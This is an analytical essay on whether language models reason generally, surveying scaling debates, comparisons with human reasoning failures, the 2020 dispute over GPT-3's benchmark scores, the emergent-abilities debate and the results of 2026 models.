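With five possible explanations available, a defender of this view can excuse any failure. If a larger model still fails, perhaps the data were wrong, and if better data don't help, perhaps the model needed longer to think. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that a model makes more mistakes once its own earlier mistakes are in the conversation, and they confirmed this by planting wrong answers there. Models with more than 200 billion parameters still had the problem, so a prediction that size would fix it would have been wrong. But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong, which is consistent with the broader claim that some change would work. No experiment can refute that broader claim, because there is always another model or method to try.

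To avoid this, defenders would have to name a task in advance, along with the remedy, how much of it is needed, the score they expect and a date. They would also have to say which changes to the network leave the basic design intact. *The Scaling Hypothesis* meets some of these conditions. It predicted that models would solve tests such as WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters, but it gave no score or date.

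*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* was more specific in June 2024. Its author, eggsyntax, gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with Python and up to 10,000 calls per puzzle, would solve 85% of the ARC puzzles, and a 75% chance that the generation after that would. Eggsyntax also gave a 65% chance that the current architecture, with tools, would go on to do original AI research, but considered this forecast too vague to score. Eighteen months later, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all the essay's specific evidence for doubt had stopped applying to the leading models within four months of publication.

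That record favours the contingent view, but developers know about the famous failures and can train against them, so an obscure test is more informative. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. He asked whether, by 2026, a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died, answering at once. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts.

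Greenblatt also wrote new questions in which each step depends on the answer to the one before, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. GPT-4 got 9.7% of these right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, though Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so there is a small chance that some of it went undetected. On questions that chain four facts, every model scored at or near chance. Gao predicted a failure, but someone who expects the limits to disappear could make an equally clear forecast by stating how well a model of a given size will answer the four-fact questions by a given date.

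### Why "contingent" does not mean "soon"

A limit can be contingent and still last for decades. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, and they come to a factor of about three or four a year. If removing some limit took ten billion times as much computation as is used now, better methods alone would need roughly 17 to 21 years to close the gap at that rate, although bigger budgets and faster chips would shorten the wait.

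In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel is "moderately bearish" about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. He observes that companies are paying to train models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things on the job. In the interview two months later, Amodei replied that the purpose is to give models enough variety to generalise, not to teach every skill. He said pretraining had worked the same way. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, and generalisation appeared when GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet. Amodei put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

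Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field needs new ideas. In a remark quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the newsletter Transformer, he called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said that the age of research had returned, "just with big computers". His view is compatible with the contingent view if the new ideas turn out to be better ways of training the same kind of network, but if general reasoning requires a different kind of network, then the limit on current ones is fixed.

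## The view that the systems already reason as generally as people do

Some people accept that language models fail at easy problems but deny that this counts against general reasoning, because people fail at easy problems too. They usually claim both that current systems meet any standard of generality that an ordinary person meets, and that generality comes in degrees and nothing, including the human mind, is fully general. LeCun agrees that nothing is fully general but thinks current systems fall well short of people, so the two claims should be considered separately.

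### An ordinary person as the standard

In July 2026, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson made a fairly careful version of the claim, that current systems are better than most people at most problems a person can solve on paper. This can be true even if some experts beat the models and the models sometimes fail oddly on simple tasks. It also leaves out physical skills, so LeCun's argument about the physical world doesn't count against it.

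Eggsyntax moved towards this view after OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than earlier models on planning puzzles, including disguised ones. A note added to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* calls the result a reason to move "significantly toward LLMs being capable of general reasoning". Eggsyntax later wrote that models' ability to generalise has limits, as people's does.

Eggsyntax's own experiments support a more modest conclusion. In the pilot study *Numberwang* (2025), models had to discover a hidden rule about lists of integers by proposing and testing hypotheses. Most did badly, though the best showed some ability. In later work, models could work out the rules of small invented scientific domains up to some level of complexity, but not very reliably. Since the domains were new, this is evidence of some general reasoning. Whether the models reason as generally as an ordinary person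 depends on how people do at the same task.

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made a broader case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They take people as the clearest example of it and a pocket calculator as a clear example of something that lacks it. They argue that we judge whether other people understand by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive. By the same standard, they conclude, today's systems are generally intelligent.

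People who hold this view answer most objections by pointing to a person, or something like one, who has the same limitation but whose reasoning nobody would question because of it. If the objection is that models have no bodies, they point to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. If it is that models make things up, they reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. If it is that models act only when someone gives them a task, they reply that the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi.

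Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes these replies, and several philosophers criticise them in the discussion below it. Daniel Story observes that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues call it an anthropocentric bias to require motor skills, which humans have. He is right that this is inconsistent. Wilson's restriction to problems on paper avoids the inconsistency but makes the claim narrower.

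Tim Maudlin raises the more serious problem that good answers don't by themselves establish intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any written test without any intelligence. He adds that the same answer can be better evidence when it comes from a person. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit, but not if the shopper knows that people have been making convincing imitations. A student who passes a law exam has probably learned to reason about law, because she can't have memorised every published answer, whereas a model might have come much closer to doing so. Marcus likewise argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks doesn't by itself imply general intelligence.

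Nobody could build Maudlin's table, however, so any real system has to get its answers some other way. His point about evidence is a good reason to discount success on exams that resemble the training data, but a much weaker reason to discount success on problems that nobody had posed before, such as open questions in mathematics.

### How people fail

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known reasoning task that people often fail. Four cards show A, B, 3 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to choose which cards to turn over to test this rule: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The right answer is A and 4. The A card breaks the rule if its number isn't 3, and the 4 card breaks it if its letter is A. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule allows any letter on the other side of a 3.

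According to Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007), typically fewer than 10% of participants choose the right pair. The most common choices are A alone, or A and 3. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* reports that about a third of roughly 100 University of Pennsylvania students got it right, though a few may have read ahead in the course materials.

People often do much better on the card task when the rule concerns something familiar, for example that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, even though the logic is the same. If failing a reworded puzzle proves that a model only matches patterns, then people's results on the card task seem to prove the same about them.

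Failing the card task doesn't show that a person or a model lacks general reasoning. Participants are often students with little reason to make an effort, and many probably give the first answer that occurs to them, much like a model that has to answer at once. General reasoning is an ability, and people don't always use the abilities they have. Their failures on the task are therefore a good argument against treating one failure as decisive, but they are not evidence that models reason well. A model's success on the task would also mean little, because the task and its solution have been in textbooks for decades.

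Eggsyntax's example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses concerns a different kind of failure. The rules are the same as in the ordinary game, and three marks in a row still win, but the board has 3⁷ = 2,187 cells and 37,969 winning lines instead of 9 cells and 8 lines. An unaided person soon loses track of them, although a short program can track them all.

Few people would conclude from this that humans can't reason generally, but people react differently when a model fails at ordinary noughts and crosses. One tester, quoted in Sotala (2025), *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 with the same trap in a single conversation. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning. Eggsyntax thinks such reactions reflect a double standard, in which people expect any general mind to manage tasks like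 those humans have practised and feel that other tasks shouldn't count. Ordinary noughts and crosses is easy for people partly because they see the board at a glance, whereas a model typically receives it as a string of text.

With pen, paper and patience, a person could play the seven-dimensional game tolerably well, which suggests that people are limited by memory rather than reasoning. o1 could write out its thoughts at length and still lost in the same way, so the comparison with people doesn't fully explain o1's failure. A later commenter reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 blocked the trap, and then beat the commenter on a three-dimensional board with 64 cells.

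Some who take this side also point out that people rarely invent concepts. People mostly apply ideas learned from others, and may come up with a new one only a few times in their lives. Everyone could see objects fall long before Newton came up with his theory of gravity. Nobody has measured how often people invent concepts, but the observation is plausible. It matters for the choice of standard because most people would also fail a test that demands invention, such as the one the foundation behind ARC-AGI plans for 2027. The observation doesn't answer Byrnes, though, because his argument is about learning concepts that others have already invented.

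### LeCun on the word "general"

In remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), LeCun drew a more radical conclusion from human limits, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said that people seem general only because the problems they can't imagine never occur to them.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and planning. People can adapt to other tasks, but often not very well. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, yet programs that are fairly easy to write play far better than he does. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

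Goldfeder and colleagues also argue mathematically that the brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and a task can be described as one. Suppose an input is 300 binary digits and the output is yes or no. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost all the functions on these inputs have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list every answer, and no brain could hold that list. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best for every problem.

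All this is true of every physical system, but it has little to do with reasoning. A function with no pattern gives people nothing to reason about, so failing to predict its outputs isn't bad reasoning. The problems people want solved nearly always have some structure. Chess is a better example because it does have structure, but the example measures how well people play, not their ability to learn the game.

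Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made roughly this reply. The Decoder reports that he distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence, which would cope with every possible environment. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he and Elon Musk argued that the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. In Webull's account of the exchange, Hassabis also pointed out that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and modern engineering. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic. He granted that the brain can in theory perform any computation but said it is hopelessly inefficient at most of them, and he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

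The word can still have a meaning even if all of this is true. Physical fitness also comes in degrees, and nobody has all of it, but one person can still be fitter than another. Goldfeder and colleagues propose comparing systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how wide a range of tasks they can learn. That is very close to what Chollet means by intelligence, so we can still ask how people and models compare if we adopt the new vocabulary.

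### What people may still do better

Critics of this view think comparing the systems' failures with people's leaves out people's main strengths. People learn from much less data, notice their mistakes and keep what they learn.

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that people generalise to a much wider range of tasks than models do, even though a typical person has read and practised far less. Training on the public web gave models broad knowledge, he writes, but later gains have come piece by piece. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of medicine, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, remove duplicates and poor material, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for practising a narrow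 set of tasks. Ng suggests that continual learning from feedback and a better grasp of images and other non-text input may explain part of people's advantage.

Chen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. That is a fair reply about skills a system already has, and under eggsyntax's definition it may be enough. But it doesn't address skills the system hasn't yet learned, which are the subject of Chollet's definition. If developers have added abilities one at a time, good results on the tasks they prepared for are also a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Amodei's answer to Patel applies here too, since he expects systems that practise on enough different tasks to generalise to others.

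Newer evidence supports his view. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. A leading model can therefore learn at least as efficiently as a typical person when only experience with the new task is counted, though it is still far behind if all earlier data is included, as Chollet would do.

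Sotala's post illustrates how people and models handle mistakes. He gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named tiles and three gaps on a three-by-three grid, and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer described repeated checks, but in its diagrams one tile vanished and later reappeared while another went missing. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, when it is 15. A commenter then tried the puzzle using only written text, as a model would. The commenter also lost track of tiles and drew the board wrongly, but noticed each time, went back, and reached a 15-move solution. The commenter could also explain that nothing shorter would work because no tile ever moved away from its target.

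OpenAI's o3 soon solved the same puzzle by writing a search program. Sotala had said in advance that such successes wouldn't change his mind, because developers can train a model on any particular task. He expected models to keep failing in puzzling ways at important tasks they hadn't been trained on. But during the discussion, he came to think that reasoning for longer and routinely checking whether anything looks wrong might fix nearly all the failures he had listed. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, and he lowered that to 30% at most.

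Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on Gemini, shares the objection that current models don't retain what they learn. He said in 2026 that he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder. People usually get much better at a new job over six months, while a model with frozen weights can improve only through its notes, and how much those can help is disputed.

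### Disagreements about facts and about words

If two people expect the same result from every experiment and still disagree, they are probably disagreeing about a word. LeCun and Hassabis largely agree on what the brain can do, and much of their exchange is about whether to call it general. Whether general intelligence includes motor skills is also a question of definition, although experiments can measure how well robots cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

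Some recent announcements are too vague to class either way. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

The disputes about learning, mistakes and memory are factual, so researchers can test them by giving people and a specific model the same unfamiliar task. They can measure how much practice each needs, how many of their own errors each catches, and how much better each is a month later. Ng and Sotala expect people to do better on at least some of these measures. Anyone who thinks that models are already as general as people in Chollet's sense should expect the models to do as well as people.

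Wilson's claim is factual too, but whether it is true depends on which problems are sampled. Exam questions favour the models, which have been trained on many like them, while problems from an ordinary working week may favour people, because many depend on things a colleague mentioned last month and nobody wrote down.

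## What uneven abilities show: fact recall, pronoun resolution and the dispute over GPT-3

Language models can do well at one task and badly at another that people find no harder. In 2020, GPT-3 answered most trivia questions correctly, but it did no better than chance when judging whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences. One early reader of its results took contrasts like this as a sign that GPT-3 wasn't a general reasoner, while another thought a larger model might well close the gaps.

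### GPT-3's scores by size

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of similar design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is usually called GPT-3. They tested the models on dozens of tasks, with many, one or no solved examples in the prompt. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

One test, TriviaQA, measures fact recall. The model gets a trivia question and has to answer from memory, with no documents to search.

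Three others measure pronoun resolution, which means working out what a word like "it" refers to. A typical Winograd schema is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." "It" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers. To test a model, researchers replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which one makes the rest of the sentence more probable. WSC presents similar problems as yes-or-no questions about whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase. Winogrande is a larger and harder collection designed to make language models fail. People score 94% on it.

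The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models received solved examples for every task except the original Winograd schemas, where examples made almost no difference to GPT-3's score.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Winograd | Winogrande | WSC | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 58.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 72.9 | 52.6 | 60.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
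| 760 million | 26.5 | 74.7 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 76.9 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 82.4 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 85.7 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 87.9 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

Fact recall improved with every increase in size. GPT-3 scored 71.2%, above the 68% of a system that other researchers had fine-tuned for such questions and that could search 21 million documents. Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The six smallest models almost always failed, while the largest, GPT-3, was perfect at two-digit addition. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and 9% on five-digit ones.

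In WiC, the test of word meaning, the model must judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the question, and none worked well.

The raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, because random guessing scores about 50% on the pronoun tests but almost nothing on TriviaQA or addition. If a model can solve some questions and picks at random on the rest, a score of 88.3% on a two-choice test means that it can solve about 77% of the questions, and 77.7% means about 55%. After this correction, GPT-3 was roughly as good at recalling trivia as at the original Winograd schemas, and noticeably worse at Winogrande.

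Memorisation could also have raised some scores. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the 273 original Winograd schemas in the training data, though in a different format, and GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the schemas their check had not flagged. Memorisation can't explain much of the arithmetic. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in the training data in the forms the researchers searched for, and many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

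### The exchange between nostalgebraist and dxu

Soon after the paper came out, nostalgebraist (2020) called it disappointing in a blog post, *GPT-3*, and argued that it mostly continued a familiar trend of making transformers bigger. He was particularly unimpressed by few-shot prompting. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests that includes WSC and WiC, one solved example helped, but more seemed to add little.

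In the discussion below the post, he sorted the curves of score against model size roughly by shape. Some, including those for WiC and for a science test called OpenBookQA, seemed to him to have levelled off well below the scores of fine-tuned models. Others, including WSC, were too noisy to read. A few, such as Winogrande, were more encouraging. He concluded that the results did not show transformers to be "very generic reasoners". The loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew, but their scores still varied widely between tasks. Even the largest model had trouble with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, and an ability as basic as arithmetic appeared only at very large scale.

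A commenter called dxu asked how he could tell two hypotheses apart. Perhaps the architecture was unsuited to the tasks with flat curves, so that larger models would bring little improvement. Or perhaps 175 billion parameters were still too few, and performance would rise sharply once models passed some threshold. Dxu thought the second possibility deserved to be taken seriously because such a rise seemed to have happened already on eight tasks. WSC and arithmetic were two of them. The others were:

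- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, flat from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and then higher at 175 billion.
- CB, which asks whether a text supports a claim, erratic up to 13 billion parameters and then much higher.
- RTE, which asks whether one sentence implies another, erratic in the smaller models and then improving.
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, with a jump at 1.3 billion parameters.
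- The third round of ANLI, a harder test of implication, at chance up to 13 billion parameters and then above it.
- Removing random symbols from between the letters of a word, with faster improvement after 6.7 billion parameters.

Nostalgebraist replied that the point had seemed fair until he looked at the graphs again. He now thought the jumps were indistinguishable from the noise he would expect when each point is based on too little data. He doubted that arguing further about how to read the plots would be productive.

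It is possible to check some of this from the scores themselves.

| Task | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| CB | 67.9 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 82.1 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| Removing symbols | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |

Nostalgebraist had a good case on CB. The test has only 56 questions, so the rise from 66.1% to 82.1% means nine more right answers, and much of that could be luck. WSC doesn't fit dxu's description either, because the score stayed at 75% as the model grew from 13 to 175 billion parameters. But BoolQ has more than 3,000 questions, so a rise of seven points is far too large to be due to the chance selection of questions. On ANLI, GPT-3 scored about seven points above chance, and Brown and colleagues put the random error at about 1.2 points. The improvement in arithmetic is also too large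 to be noise, and nostalgebraist didn't claim that it was.

It is also doubtful that all the curves he calls flat are flat. On OpenBookQA, the three largest models scored 55.2%, 60.8% and 65.4%, so performance was still rising with size, though it remained well short of the best fine-tuned system's 87.2%.

Even perfectly measured curves would not have settled the question. A jump on BoolQ shows that jumps can happen, but gives little reason to expect one on WiC. Models would score 50% on WiC at every size tested if their architecture was wrong for the task, or if they were all still below the threshold. Only larger models could have distinguished the two hypotheses, and Brown and colleagues had trained none. Their series also had no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where most of the interesting changes took place.

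Dxu also complained that nostalgebraist had made no predictions of his own, so no result could have surprised him. Nostalgebraist answered that he would have predicted roughly what happened, a continuation of existing trends. In a later review of the post, he stood by most of his criticisms but withdrew some of the rhetoric. He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but admitted that he had sounded more confident than he had reason to be.

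### Prompting and fine-tuning as measures of ability

Both hypotheses assume that GPT-3 couldn't do WiC. Another commenter reported that someone had since closed half the gap on WiC by writing better prompts, with no fine-tuning. GPT-3 therefore already had some of the ability, and at least part of its failure wasn't due to architecture or scale.

In his longer post of 2021, nostalgebraist's main objection to the few-shot results was that a prompt gives a language model no incentive to answer correctly. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, he wrote, researchers put food at the end. A language model's training only rewarded it for guessing how a text continues, and because many human writers make mistakes, a good guess may include one. Fine-tuning is more like the food, since it shows the model directly which outputs count as right.

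He compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an earlier transformer about 500 times smaller, which researchers had fine-tuned on each task. He wrote that GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large on most tasks. This fairly describes their SuperGLUE averages, 71.8 for GPT-3 and 69.0 for BERT-Large, but not their scores on the separate tests. GPT-3 scored higher on four of the eight tests and lower on the other four, often by a lot. It scored 92.0% against 70.6% at picking the likelier cause or effect of an event, and 80.1% against 64.6% on the hidden test questions of WSC. On WiC, BERT-Large scored 69.6% and GPT-3 49.4%. BERT-Large had also been trained on 125,000 examples across the eight tests, though only a few hundred for some of them, while GPT-3 was given 32 for each.

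Nostalgebraist thought the comparison meant that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or making a model 500 times larger had added surprisingly little. He couldn't tell which, and compared the paper to a report on a superintelligent alien that gave only the alien's score on an IQ test it took while blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess.

BERT is a transformer too, so BERT-Large's result on WiC rules out the claim that transformers in general are unsuited to the task. But each position in BERT can also draw on the text after it, which GPT-3's attention doesn't allow. Brown and colleagues suggested that this might explain GPT-3's poor results on tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. When GPT-3 processes the first sentence of a WiC question, it can't yet take the second into account. The gains that Leviathan and colleagues got by repeating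 the prompt fit this explanation. Nostalgebraist later added a note about P-tuning, a method from March 2021 in which training adjusts the prompt itself. P-tuning made GPT-style models competitive on SuperGLUE with BERT models of similar size, so the one-way design can't have been much of an obstacle on these tests.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, can overstate what a model could already do, because it may teach the model something new. Nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because researchers had found that adjusting only a model's bias terms, a small set of numbers that make existing patterns count for more or less, could give the benefits of full fine-tuning. It would be surprising if such a small change created a new skill. Still, a high score after extensive fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model had the ability before, just as a low score from prompting is weak evidence that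 the ability is missing.

The role of solved examples in a prompt is also unclear. Examples improved GPT-3's translations from French, although nobody learns French from a hundred pairs of sentences. The blogger janus looked at GPT-3's failures without examples and found that it had often produced a blank line or another French phrase instead of attempting a translation. The examples seemed to indicate that the task was translation, rather than teach the model how to translate.

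Nostalgebraist saw the same ambiguity in arithmetic. GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case it should hardly need 50 solved sums to recognise another one. Or it might be able to learn any system of rules from examples, including an invented arithmetic in which "+" means something else. He thought this ability would be remarkable in a language model, but doubted that GPT-3 had it.

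The scores on two-digit addition mostly support his doubts. GPT-3 got 76.9% with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with fifty, so nearly all the gain came from the first example. The model with 13 billion parameters got 15.4%, 73.0% and 55.5%, so it did worse with fifty examples than with one. This is hard to explain if the model was learning to add from the examples. But when the task was to remove random symbols from a word, GPT-3 kept improving with more examples, from 8.3% to 45.4% and then 67.2%. That task is unlikely to occur in ordinary text, and Brown and colleagues think the model probably learned it from the prompt.

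### How scoring can create a jump

Dxu's argument depended on sudden improvements, which researchers soon began to study. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Many apparent examples came from BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks assembled by 450 researchers.

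In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each of an answer's *k* tokens right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and only a completely correct answer counts, the expected score is *p*^*k*. LeCun used the same formula and assumption for long answers. For a five-token answer, the results are as follows:

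| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 60% adds only five points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. A model could therefore improve steadily while its score stayed close to zero and then rose sharply. Counting the number of incorrect tokens instead would show the steady improvement. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, because a model gets no credit for making the right option more probable until that option is the most probable.

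Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to improve suddenly with size when scored by exact answers, but smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the problems, were right more often than chance. On BIG-bench, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

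The uneven spacing of the model sizes adds to the effect. On three-digit addition, the three largest models in Brown and colleagues' table scored 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%. If each sum has three digits and errors are independent, these scores correspond to getting 21%, 44% and 93% of digits right. The last increase in digit accuracy is the largest, but it came from a thirteenfold increase in model size, while the previous one came from only a doubling, so digit accuracy rose more slowly per doubling in the last step.

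In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, several researchers objected to the conclusion. Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, so a jump in exact answers is a real change in what a model is good for. Tianshi Li pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in practice. Alex Tamkin, of Anthropic, said some jumps remain even in tasks with a single step or continuous scoring.

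Later work supports Tamkin. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some discontinuities remain when the scoring changes. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can split into models that have the ability and models that lack it, so the average rises gradually. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. That is a real threshold of the kind dxu had in mind, but nobody has shown that GPT-3's scores jumped for this reason.

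This weakens both sides of the 2020 dispute. If a jump can come from the scoring, dxu's list is poor evidence for thresholds in the models. Scoring can also make steady progress look flat, so nostalgebraist's flat curves are poor evidence that progress had stopped. Dxu's practical conclusion, that nobody should rule out large gains on tasks with low scores, holds up better than the argument for it.

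### The profile in 2026

By late 2026, the tasks that divided readers of the GPT-3 paper had largely dropped out of the discussion of leading models. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a 3 September post about the release of OpenAI's model of that name, Willison (2026) lists tests of computer security, unfamiliar games, very long documents and programming, but none of pronoun resolution. The original Winograd schemas would be a poor test now, since so many were in GPT-3's training data. It is also hard to see how a model could complete long programming tasks from written instructions if it often mistook what "it" referred to.

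Unaided, models seem to recall single facts well but do worse when they must combine several at once. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro added two recalled numbers without a mistake, but every model scored at or near chance on questions that chained four facts. In ordinary use, a model can write down each fact as it goes, or look it up.

The gaps are now elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the security test ExploitBench and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the two models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's large gains in security evidently didn't come with equal gains everywhere. It did better on the same firm's index of coding agents, where it matched the earlier Claude Fable 5 at less than half the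 cost per task.

Some earlier weaknesses have almost disappeared. In a test that hides eight items in a long text, Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts up to twice that length. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens.

How a model is tested still affects its apparent profile of strengths and weaknesses, as it did with WiC. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI that let it keep its earlier reasoning. Someone who saw only the lower score might have listed unfamiliar games among its weaknesses.

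### Whether unevenness counts against generality

Inferring a lack of general reasoning from uneven scores assumes that a general reasoner would do about equally well at everything. But there is no neutral way to judge whether two tasks are equally hard. ExploitGym may be harder than ExploitBench for people as well as for Astra. When people call a model's abilities uneven, they usually mean that the order of tasks from easiest to hardest is different for the model than for them.

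The order of difficulty was certainly different for GPT-3. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, it got 65.2% right, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. Yet it succeeded less than 1% of the time at reading a word written backwards, which people find easy because they see the letters. This failure reflects GPT-3's input more than its reasoning, because it received tokens, most of which stand for several letters, and needed the spelling of each token before it could start.

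Dxu went further and argued that it is a mistake to judge models on human terms. He thought that transformers have no natural affinity for arithmetic, so GPT-3 learning it at all is evidence that it can generalise. This argument has some merit, but it is incomplete. If success at an awkward task is evidence for generality, failure at one must be at least weak evidence against it, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

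Unevenness within a single skill is more informative than unevenness between skills. The column method of addition repeats the same step in every column, so if GPT-3 had been using such a method, its accuracy per digit should have stayed about the same as the sums got longer. Assuming that errors in different digits are independent, its scores correspond to getting 100% of digits right in two-digit sums, 93% in three-digit sums, 71% in four-digit sums and 62% in five-digit sums. If it had stayed at 93%, it would have got about 70% of five-digit sums completely right, but it got only 9%. Although its two-digit sums were perfect, it evidently had no general method of addition that it could carry out immediately.

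This counts against general reasoning in GPT-3 when it answers immediately, but it doesn't point to a fixed limit. Small transformers trained on arithmetic have learned to carry correctly, and writing out the steps lets a model handle one column at a time.

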